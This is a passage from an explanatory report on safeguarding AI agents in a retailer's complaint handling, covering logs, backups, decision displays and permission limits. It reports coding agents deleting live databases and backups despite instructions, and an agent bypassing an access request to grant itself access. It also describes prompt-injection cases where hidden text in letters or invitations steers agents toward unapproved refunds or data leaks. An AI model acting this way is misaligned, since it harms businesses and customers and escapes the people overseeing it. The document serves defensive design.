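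A similar case followed on 24 April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that an agent in the coding program Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups with a single request to Railway. Some rental companies could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

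Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it full control of the account. The 48-hour delay applied to deletions through Railway's website, but the agent used an older route that deleted the data at once. The same request made the backups appear unavailable, but Railway kept separate off-site copies for disasters and recovered the data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the older route and also delayed the deletion of backups.

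Lost data cannot always be fully recovered. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, and its count is of little use for estimating how often agents fail unless we know how many ran without trouble.

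Finding out who or what caused a data loss can also be difficult. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, a Swedish production lost a finished season of *The Challenge* when its backup system failed. A newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster blamed human error. A protected log of every deletion could help settle such a dispute.

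In both the Grigorev and PocketOS cases, the agent could use one command to remove both the data and the customer's usual means of restoring it. An agent must therefore not be able to alter or delete its own log or backups. The retailer should keep both in a separate account, whose password or token never appears in any file the agent can read. The log should accept new entries but no edits, and deleting a database should never delete its backups. The agent also shouldn't be able to change how long the retailer keeps them, since shortening that period to a day would have much the same effect as deleting them.

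### Late discovery, storage and erasure

One objection is that people often discover errors too late for a simple reversal. Patil and colleagues note that delayed feedback allows further changes to build on a mistake. The retailer can shorten the delay with a daily count of changes by field. If the agent normally corrects five addresses a day, 300 in one night will stand out even though each change looks harmless. The retailer also has to keep the log long enough. A customer who orders only at Christmas may not notice a wrong address for 11 months, so a 30-day log would not help her.

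Storage is less of a concern for a log than for full copies. If each of the retailer's 1,000 weekly cases changes three fields and each change takes a one-kilobyte entry, a year's log takes up about 156 megabytes. Thirty daily copies of a 50-gigabyte database would need 1.5 terabytes, although many systems save space by storing only what has changed since the last copy. The retailer could keep the log for a year and full snapshots for a few weeks.

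Reversible logs are hardest to reconcile with privacy law, because they keep old addresses and quotations from letters. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example when an organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose. Exceptions include data that the organisation has to keep by law or needs for legal claims, but it can't keep personal data indefinitely just because the data might be useful one day.

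A common answer is to keep different parts of each log entry for different periods. After a year, for example, the retailer could delete the old value, the new value and the quoted source, but keep the run number, the time and the name of the field. It could then no longer reverse the change, but an auditor could still see that the agent had made one. Customer numbers and staff names can also identify people, so the retailer would need a reason to keep them.

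If a customer asks for erasure sooner, the retailer has to find her details in a log that accepts no edits. The retailer can plan for this by storing personal values in a separate table and keeping only a reference to them in the log. An authorised employee can then delete the values without editing the log.

The retailer can also encrypt each customer's values with a different key and destroy that key on request. This makes the values unreadable in every copy, including backups that nobody can edit, as long as no backup contains the key. The retailer should ask a lawyer whether destroying the key is enough in its case, because the encrypted data still exists.

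Restoring old data can also undo an erasure. If the retailer erases a customer's record on Tuesday and loads Monday's snapshot on Wednesday, her details come back. The retailer needs a list of erased customer numbers, stored outside the snapshots, so that software can delete those records again before staff use the restored database. The software should check the same list before it reverses a faulty run.

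## Separating evidence from judgement in a recommendation

The employee on the grinder case still has to decide whether to refund the customer. Suppose the agent advises her: "The courier delivered the grinder undamaged on 5 March and the customer did not complain until 9 March, so she probably cracked the lid herself. Refuse the refund. Confidence: high."

Much of this is guesswork, though it reads like a report of the file. The courier recorded no damage to the parcel, but it was sealed, so that record can't establish whether the lid inside was damaged. Treating the four-day gap as a sign of misuse is an inference, even though the gap itself is a fact. Citations alone would not expose the problem, because both dates have a genuine source.

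### The parts of a recommendation

The employee needs to distinguish the sourced facts, the agent's inferences from them, the decision criteria and their weights, the recommendation, the confidence in it, and what would change it. Advice in that form looks like this.

| Part | The grinder case |
|---|---|
| Sourced facts | The courier recorded no damage to the parcel on 5 March (delivery scan). The customer wrote on 9 March that the lid had arrived cracked (letter). Her photograph shows one crack at the rim (photograph). The retailer refunds goods that arrive damaged (refund policy). |
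| Inference | The customer probably cracked the lid after delivery. |
| Criteria and weights | The case depends on whether the lid arrived cracked. A wrong refund and a wrong refusal count as equally bad. |
| Recommendation | Refuse the refund. |
| Confidence | Low, because no source shows the lid's condition when the customer opened the parcel. |
| What would change it | A photograph of the packaging, or similar complaints about the same batch. |

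The agent now has to give a reason for its confidence, and the file contained none for "high".

The employee may disagree with the weights. Suppose a wrong refund costs the retailer €40, the price of the grinder, and she puts the cost of a wrong refusal at €120 because it could lose a customer. A refund is then the better choice whenever

chance that the lid arrived cracked × €120 > chance that it did not × €40

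This holds if the chance that the lid arrived cracked is above 25%. Even if the agent is right that misuse is more likely, at 60%, the remaining 40% is enough to justify a refund. The original advice went straight from "probably" to "refuse". The weights are company policy, so the retailer should set them rather than leave them to the model.

Listing the criteria also makes it easier to notice a missing one. EU consumer law generally presumes that a fault appearing within a year of delivery was there from the start, so the retailer would have to prove misuse. Someone who knows the law could notice that this presumption is missing much faster in the table than in a fluent paragraph.

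### Earlier practice in intelligence, medicine and forensic science

Other professions adopted similar separations after serious mistakes. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies reported in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion, and in 2004 a Senate committee concluded that most of the estimate's major judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it.

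Congress then required standards for analysis, which the agencies received in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Under the directive, analysts must distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, describe the quality of their sources and consider alternatives. Since a 2015 revision, they must also keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, while confidence depends on how well supported the judgement is, so an analyst can be highly confident that something is unlikely.

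Organisations that wrote medical treatment guidelines used many incompatible systems to grade their advice, and some tied the strength of the advice directly to the type of study behind it. In 2000, an international group began work on a common system called GRADE. Guideline panels using GRADE first rate the certainty of the evidence from high to very low. They then separately label the recommendation strong or weak after considering benefits, harms, costs and what patients value. A panel can therefore strongly recommend a treatment on poor evidence if patients would otherwise probably die. It can also make a weak recommendation on excellent evidence if reasonable patients would disagree about whether the side effects are worth it.

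In forensic science, the problem was the order in which examiners saw information. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's inspector general found that examiners had partly reasoned backwards, using Mayfield's clear print to "find" features in the blurred one from Madrid. Under sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA analysis in 2008, the examiner interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's. The retailer can do the same by asking the employee what the photograph shows before she reads that the agent suspects misuse.

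### Three ways to show a recommendation

The simplest display puts the evidence and the recommendation on screen together. Komodo Health's *AIMI Recommends*, which helps specialists handle medical enquiries, shows each of the agent's proposals on a card. A "Check Source" button opens the original email, so a specialist can look at the evidence without accepting the proposal.

Two other features of the panel favour the agent's view. The specialist has to give a reason for rejecting a proposal but not for accepting one. The panel also leaves out possible adverse events and product complaints that the agent has marked "Not Recommended". These stay in a log for auditors, but if the agent wrongly dismisses a report of a side effect, the specialist sees no card prompting them to reconsider. The retailer should make accepting and rejecting equally easy, and list the issues that the agent dismissed.

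In the second design, the employee sees the evidence, records her own answer and only then sees the recommendation. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing design, because it interrupts automatic acceptance. Other versions make people wait for the recommendation or ask to see it.

The third design gives evidence without a recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls it "evaluative AI" and illustrates it with two hypothetical friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that justifying it does little to help someone who disagrees.

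For the grinder, an evaluative display would have two columns, "refund" and "refuse". The customer's letter and photograph would support a refund, and the delivery scan would weakly support a refusal. Miller proposes this approach for infrequent medium- and high-stakes decisions, when people have time to explore the options. A disputed injury claim fits that description better than the day's other 199 complaints.

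### Experiments on overreliance

A wrong recommendation can lead even experienced professionals to misjudge a case. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong, so the figures don't predict error rates in a hospital.

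*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises a finding by Bansal and colleagues (2021) that explanations can make people more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. Many researchers had hoped explanations would help people notice bad advice. In the study, participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved their performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

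*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A supporting passage beside each fact meets that condition, but a page of reasoning about misuse may not.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people, who chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Participants either decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited for it or had to ask for it. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But Miller describes the reduction as slight and notes that overall performance did not differ significantly. *AI Watchdog*, by contrast, reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

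Tests of evaluative AI have had conflicting results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which showing evidence for each option, without a recommendation, improved accuracy and reduced overreliance compared with giving a recommendation and explanation. This approach also slightly increased underreliance, the rejection of correct advice.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the study, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. Their score was the average squared gap between their estimates and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

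| What participants saw | Average score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score were not statistically significant, so the last row doesn't prove that evaluative AI lowered people's scores. Only 63% of that group opened the evidence on both sides every time. Hiding the evidence behind buttons may have been a mistake, but people who saw all of it automatically did not do significantly better. The participants were laypeople making only four estimates, whereas Miller had in mind experts facing serious decisions.

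### Experiments with language models

Language models can write longer and more persuasive explanations than the systems in most of these studies, but such explanations don't necessarily improve decisions. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicting incomes or repeat offending received a language model's analysis alongside another AI's recommendation. The analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the recommendation, whether they saw it all at once or in sequence.

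In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, each with a model's verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open on the same screen. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. How often participants used the verdicts did not differ significantly among those who saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the model's uncertainty, or no explanation.

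However, explanations reduced reading. Without one, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. The retailer could therefore show the evidence first and keep the agent's explanation hidden by default. Everyone in the experiment had access to the evidence, so the results can't show how much the evidence itself reduced overreliance. Warren and colleagues also removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability. An employee should always see whether a figure comes from the courier or the customer.

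The format of an explanation can also change how people respond to errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not significantly improve accuracy.

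Radiologists were also most likely to accept wrong advice when it came as a list. When both the top diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed it 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning. This counts somewhat against the idea that showing several options keeps people open-minded, although a ranked list still amounts to a recommendation, which Miller's design avoids. The percentages come from few cases, since the list's top answer was wrong in only seven of the 20. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases where it was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

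In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after giving their own diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, so this trial does not support the idea that deciding first improves accuracy.

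The study does show that a doctor's answers can influence the AI's. In the AI-second group, the model received the doctor's answers along with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but its output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases. The figure was only 3% when the AI went first and its output was compared with diagnoses a doctor had reached alone. If the retailer asks employees to decide first, its software should keep their answers from the agent until the agent has finished its own. Otherwise the agent may agree with them because it has seen their answers, and the match will look like independent confirmation.

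Underreliance also appears in these trials. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI help and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer because of the AI, but they often failed to benefit from its better answers.

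### Time, effort and preference

A display that makes people sceptical can therefore do harm if the agent is usually right. Suppose ten of the retailer's 200 daily recommendations are wrong. If employees accept eight of those and reject two good ones, they make ten wrong decisions. If a new display cuts the bad recommendations they accept to four but raises the good ones they reject to ten, they make 14. The change may still be worthwhile if those 14 do less harm in total than the original ten, which is another reason to set the weights explicitly.

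In Kornowicz's experiment, people who saw only evidence took 15 seconds longer per estimate than those who saw only a recommendation. At that rate, handling 200 complaints a day would take an extra 50 minutes. Participants did not report significantly more mental effort, but they had only four estimates to make.

People also say they want one thing and then prefer another. When Miller described his two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Yet in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found such designs frustrating or cumbersome.

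Asking employees for a written judgement 200 times a day would probably cause the same fatigue as constant approval prompts. The retailer could instead show the evidence and recommendation together for routine refunds, and ask for the employee's judgement before showing the recommendation only when the agent proposes a refusal or the customer reports an injury. If there are 20 such cases a day and each takes an extra minute, this adds 20 minutes of work a day. A blind comparison on a few routine cases would also help show whether employees are still thinking for themselves.

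### When one model selects the evidence and draws the conclusion

The main objection to all these displays is that they may separate evidence from judgement only on the screen. If the same model chooses the facts and makes the recommendation, it can settle on a refusal and then fill the facts row with whatever supports it. Every fact could be true and correctly cited, and the employee would still not see the earlier complaints about cracked lids because the agent left them out.

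Even without such a bias, models may weigh conflicting evidence badly. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested how models choose when text, figures and forecasts from outside tools conflict. The models followed the most recent source more consistently than the one with the higher stated reliability. A complaints agent with the same tendency might favour yesterday's email over an older, signed delivery record.

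Ordinary software could gather the evidence so that the model making the recommendation doesn't select it. For every damage complaint, the software could fetch the letters, photographs, delivery scan, policy and recent complaints about the same product. *CLEAR* (2026), a system for medical questions, obtains one candidate answer from the model's own knowledge, one from a curated collection and one from newly retrieved sources. A verifier then compares them with the evidence and can return "needs more search" instead of picking one. The verifier still has to weigh conflicting sources, so it may share the model's biases.

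The retailer can also require an argument against the recommendation. A second model, with access to the full file, could argue for a refund without seeing the first model's reasons for refusing. If the first model writes the opposing argument itself, it may write a weak one that makes its recommendation look stronger. A useful test of the opposing argument is whether it brings in a document that the first model left out.

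Fixed decision rules go further by taking the final choice away from the model. In *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026), ordinary software assesses the wear on a cutting tool and assigns an action code. A language model then explains the evidence to the operator but cannot change the code. Similarly, the retailer's software could apply the refund policy to facts an employee has confirmed, and leave the agent to explain the result.

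*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) develops this idea for cases where a model has to interpret many sources. The model reads each source separately and returns a hypothesis, a reliability grade, its reasons and a reference to the source. The grade depends on observable features, such as the length of the source, because models' own statements of confidence are poorly calibrated. A fixed rule then combines the results, and it can return "no conclusion" if the evidence is too thin.

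Wu tested the reading method at the software company Atlassian by having the system identify why each of 33 cases had ended as it did. Separate reading raised precision (the share of the system's answers that were right) to 82%, from 65% when everything went into one prompt, but lowered recall (the share of the right answers that it found) from 61% to 46%. After Wu added a fallback to the most common reason, the two methods tied on a score that combines precision and recall. Because there were so few cases, he treats the results as descriptive only.

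He also identifies a flaw in the kind of rule his own system used, which added up points from the sources that supported a conclusion. Suppose misuse occurs in 20% of disputed complaints, so the starting odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The model finds signs of misuse in 90% of sources when it happened and in 20% when it did not. Each source with such signs multiplies the odds of misuse by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, and each source without them by 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125.

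two of three sources suggest misuse: 0.25 × 4.5² × 0.125 = 0.63, a probability of 39%

two of six sources suggest misuse: 0.25 × 4.5² × 0.125⁴ = 0.0012, a probability of 0.1%

A rule that counts only the positive signs gives both cases the same score. Wu calls this "count-scale drift", because the evidence needed for a conclusion falls as the system consults more sources. He proposes including the negative evidence, as above, but has not tested this in practice. The calculation also assumes that the sources are independent and that each could reveal misuse. A delivery scan could not, so the lack of any sign of misuse in it should not count in the customer's favour.

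Wu advises against separate reading when sources are few, similar and undisputed, as they are in most complaints. Fixed rules don't remove judgement, since someone has to choose the weights, and a bad rule will cause the same mistake in every case it covers. But the retailer can read the rule, test it on old complaints and correct it once, which it can't do with reasoning that a model generates anew for each complaint.

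### When a recommendation counts as a decision

Under EU law, calling an output a recommendation doesn't settle who made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Article 22 applies whether or not an AI system falls under the human oversight duties in Article 14 of the AI Act.

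The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her only a general outline and claimed that the details were a trade secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when a consumer's score was too low. The EU court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bank might be unable to explain the score and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to.

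The ruling matters most to companies that supply scores to others, such as a firm whose agent rates tenants for landlords. Refusing a refund for a coffee grinder may not affect anyone seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. Using the retailer's agent to decide who could buy on credit would be much closer to the SCHUFA case.

Adding an employee who clicks "accept" would not necessarily take such a decision outside Article 22. European data protection authorities say human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If employees accept 199 of 200 recommendations within a few seconds each, the retailer will struggle to show that they did more than pass on the agent's decision. A record of the judgements employees made before seeing the agent's advice would be better evidence.

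## Limiting what an agent may trigger

Suppose the employee decides to refund the customer after all, because the retailer can't show that she cracked the lid. The agent now has to start the refund workflow, which pays out €40. The main control on this step is a permission boundary.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not enough

The retailer could write "never refund more than €100" in the agent's instructions, and the agent would probably comply most of the time. But the model also reads the customer's letter, which can influence what it does next too. The Replit agent deleted a live database despite explicit instructions.

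*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a prompt cannot enforce a policy. The model can propose an action, but software outside the model has to be able to refuse it and record why. The review accepts that training can teach models to give less weight to instructions in untrusted text, which reduces the number of bad proposals. Some still get through, and an attacker can keep trying. If instructions hidden in a letter work 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 such letters succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A €100 limit in the payment system applies to every letter, including any that succeed.

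Agents can also overstep when no attacker is involved. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes testing a company assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala recommends that the application refuse an agent's call to grant access, whatever prompted it.

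*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principles behind these limits. Least privilege keeps the agent's powers small. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, so the agent can't go around the check. If the payment system enforces the €100 limit on its current interface but still accepts any amount through an old one, the retailer has no reliable limit. PocketOS lost its database partly because an older route lacked the usual delay on deletions.

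Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that systems refuse access by default. The retailer should therefore list what the agent may do and block everything else, since it can't foresee everything the agent might try.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic example of a program misusing its authority. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler (a program that translates code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer, who had no right to change the billing file, named it as the file for his output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

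Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to specify which it was using. Programmers call a trusted program in this position a confused deputy, because someone can lead it to use its authority for the wrong party. Hardy's solution was the "capability", which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket for access to a particular object. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for his own output file, and the company would give it one for the statistics file, but neither ticket would give access to the billing records.

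The complaints agent similarly has the retailer's authority to pay refunds, and it reads letters from people who have no such authority. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which text the agent was only supposed to read directs its actions. The harm then depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment, not on how sophisticated the hidden text is.

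In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) point out that a customer service agent serves many people with conflicting aims, so no single customer's wishes should determine what it can do. They cite a June 2026 article by the security journalist Brian Krebs, who reported that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts.

### The agent's identity and delegated authority

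The payment system can apply special limits to the agent only if it can tell the agent apart from staff. If the agent logs in with a shared administrator account, the system treats its requests like an administrator's. AWS advises giving each type of agent its own role, separate from the roles of human operators.

AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user from agents that start on a schedule or after an alarm. An agent acting for a user should stay within that user's permissions. The retailer's overnight formatting job has no user whose permissions could limit it, so it needs its own narrow role and a named employee responsible for it.

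Amazon also uses the term "permissions boundary" in a narrower sense, for a policy in its access system that sets the maximum permissions a user or role can receive from its own policies. The boundary grants no permissions itself. A cap inside the retailer's payment software is a permission boundary in the wider sense used here, although it doesn't use Amazon's feature.

When the complaints agent acts for an employee, its authority should be the overlap of three sets of permissions:

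what the agent can do = what its role allows ∩ what the employee may do ∩ what the task needs

Suppose the employee may approve refunds of up to €500, the agent's role allows €100, and she has accepted a refund of €40. The agent can then pay €40. If a colleague with no authority over refunds runs the agent, it can't pay anything.

The agent must prove this authority to the payment system. It can do this with a token issued through OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another. An ordinary OAuth permission may be as broad as "send email" or "make payments", without specifying the recipient or purpose. Two published extensions add detail to the token. OAuth Token Exchange lets the agent obtain a token that identifies both the agent and the employee it is acting for. Rich Authorization Requests let the token specify one action on one resource. For the grinder,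 the token might contain the following:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent | Complaints agent, version 3.2 |
| Acting for | Employee 117 |
| Action | Pay refund |
| Order | 7731 |
| Maximum amount | €40 |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue |
| Uses | One |

Anyone who stole this token could at most send the customer the refund she was already due. To enforce the last field, the payment system has to record which tokens it has accepted. As Biometric Update notes, neither extension specifies what an employee may delegate, so the retailer has to decide that.

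The token is only as trustworthy as the employee's acceptance of the refund. If the agent can click "accept" on her behalf, the record doesn't prove that she accepted it. For higher-risk requests, Vuppala recommends a confirmation that an agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap on the employee's own device.

Many organisations seem far from this. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. They caution that surveys by vendors and industry associations may reflect commercial interests.

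### Limiting tools and arguments

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. It attributes the problem to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy, and each needs a different remedy. For example, the retailer can remove the complaints agent's tool for issuing gift vouchers if the agent never needs it, restrict the agent's payment login if it can also change customers' bank details, and add an approval step if the agent pays refunds that nobody has approved.

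Removing a tool is usually more reliable than restricting its use. The security guide *Identity & Policy / Agent Identity & Governance* recommends removing a dangerous capability rather than adding a quota or confirmation that someone might bypass.

The list of tools can also grow without anyone at the retailer noticing. If the payment provider adds a "bulk refund" function to its connector, the agent may be able to use it the same day. The retailer's software should block new functions until someone has reviewed them. The reviewer should test what a function does, because a supplier's description may be out of date or deliberately misleading.

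The retailer can also limit the arguments (the details the agent supplies with each call). The refund tool needs an order number and an amount, but not a bank account, because the payment system can look up the original payment method. Without a field for another account, the agent can't send the money elsewhere, even if a letter contains instructions to do so.

### Limiting amounts and rates

Limits on amounts and rates reduce the damage when other controls fail. For example, if the payment system rejects any refund above €100 and allows the agent 60 refunds a day, the agent can refund at most €6,000 a day.

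largest possible loss in a day = €100 × 60 = €6,000

This limit holds whatever the agent reads and however badly it reasons. If the agent normally pays 40 refunds a day, averaging €40 each, the usual total is €1,600. The caps leave room for a busy day, but in the worst case they allow nearly four times that total. Adding a daily cap of €2,500 on the total would reduce the worst case to that amount.

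The €6,000 figure is correct only if the payment system counts refunds properly. If three copies of the agent each have their own counter, the worst case is €18,000. If the counter resets at midnight, the agent could pay 60 refunds just before and 60 just after, losing €12,000 within minutes. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. The system also has to reserve a place in the count before it pays, or two simultaneous requests could both take the last place.

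The loss also depends on how soon someone notices. A fault that lasted from Friday evening until Monday morning could use up the full allowance three times, costing €18,000. An alert at the 50th refund would help only if someone were on duty to receive it.

A refund cap can still let incorrect refunds through, and it covers only refunds. An agent that has reached its refund limit might still send replacement grinders, so those need a limit too. An attacker could also use up the day's allowance and leave honest customers waiting. The retailer should therefore pass further requests to staff instead of rejecting them.

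### Test systems and the stop switch

Staff need to try out changes to the refund workflow without paying anyone, so the retailer should give test agents separate accounts and tokens that the live payment system doesn't accept. A label or an instruction is a weaker safeguard, since an agent can mistake a live system for a test one, as in the case Antipov reported. The retailer should also keep live tokens off the computers that test agents use, because an agent may find one, as happened at PocketOS.

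The retailer also needs a stop switch that makes the payment system reject every call from the agent, because a message telling the agent to stop would work only if the model obeyed it. Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user gives an agent access to a database for an hour but withdraws it after 45 minutes. If the agent tries to use the database at minute 50, the system must refuse, even if the agent still has its credentials.

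Calls already in progress are harder to handle. The retailer has to decide in advance whether the payment system should complete or cancel them. Staff can then use the log to find cases that stopped halfway and carry out the compensating actions each case needs.

### A policy for refunds

The retailer can write its refund policy in words that the finance team understands, and programmers can turn each line into a check.

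| Subject | The payment system pays only if |
|---|---|
| Caller | The complaints agent presents a valid token and is acting for an employee who may approve refunds |
| Reason | That employee accepted a refund for this order in the last 24 hours, and the case is still open |
| Amount | It is no more than she accepted, no more than the customer paid minus any earlier refunds, and no more than €100 |
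| Destination | The money goes back to the original payment method |
| Frequency | The order has had no other refund, and the agent has paid fewer than 60 refunds in the last 24 hours |
| Stop switch | The agent's payments are switched on |

In all other cases, the system refuses, logs the reason and passes the request to an employee.

In the grinder case, employee 117 accepts a €40 refund for order 7731 at 14:05. An authorisation service, ordinary software with no AI model, finds her acceptance and issues the token. The agent calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The payment system confirms that the customer paid €40 and has not already been refunded, and that the agent has paid 22 refunds in the last 24 hours. It then refunds the customer's card and logs the call, the token and the rules it applied.

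The agent should tell the customer that the money is on its way only after the payment system confirms the payment. Vuppala makes a similar point about access to data. Even after someone approves a request, the employee can't open the file if a licence is missing.

An hour later, the agent opens a complaint about a late parcel. Hidden text in the complaint leads it to request an €85 refund on order 6902. The authorisation service finds no acceptance for that order, so it doesn't issue a token. The agent calls the payment system anyway with the token from the grinder case. That token covers a different order, and the agent has already used it, so the payment system rejects the call, logs the reason and passes the request to an employee.

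This process did not depend on identifying the letter as an attack. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant has permission only to read the calendar, so the system refuses both the salary lookup and the email. The user can then review the refusal and allow the action once if it was legitimate.

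The policy will also block some legitimate refunds, such as one to a customer who has closed the card she paid with, or one for a €180 order. Surapani and colleagues criticize studies for almost always omitting the share of legitimate actions that a system refuses. A system that refused everything would get a perfect score for stopping attacks. The retailer should therefore count its mistaken refusals as well as the bad payments it stops.

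### Preventing duplicate runs

A correct refund can still be issued twice if the agent retries after a lost connection or a scheduled job starts twice. The idempotency keys that Sah and colleagues tested protect against this, but only if the retailer sets them up properly.

The retailer's workflow software should create the key once, before the first attempt, and reuse it for every retry. The key might combine the case number with the number of the accepted proposal, such as "case 5512, refund 1". If the agent made up a new key for each attempt, the payment system would treat every retry as a new refund.

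The payment system stores the key with the order, the amount and the result. If the same request arrives again, it returns the first result without paying. If the key arrives with a different amount, the system refuses the request. It must keep each key for longer than anyone might keep retrying. If it deletes keys after 24 hours, a payment whose confirmation was lost on Friday could go through again on Monday.

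Keys don't prevent a second payment if two employees accept the same refund in separate cases, because each case has its own key. The rule of one refund per order does prevent it. To check the whole arrangement, the retailer can adapt a test from Biometric Update by simulating a lost connection just after the payment, retrying, and confirming that only one refund exists.

### Where to put the check

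The payment system receives every refund request but not the letter that led to it. A check in the agent's own software has access to the letter and the rest of the case, but the agent may be able to reach the payment system by another route. Surapani and colleagues compare six possible places for a check and find throughout that checks closer to the model have access to more of the task but block the action less reliably.

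They therefore recommend several layers. At the retailer, the agent's software could stop calls that don't fit the current case, and the payment system would make the final decision. A full check of the task, the source of the request and the chain of authority might take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. That could slow down an agent that makes hundreds of calls per task but would hardly matter for 60 refunds a day.

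### Seven requirements, and the weakest one

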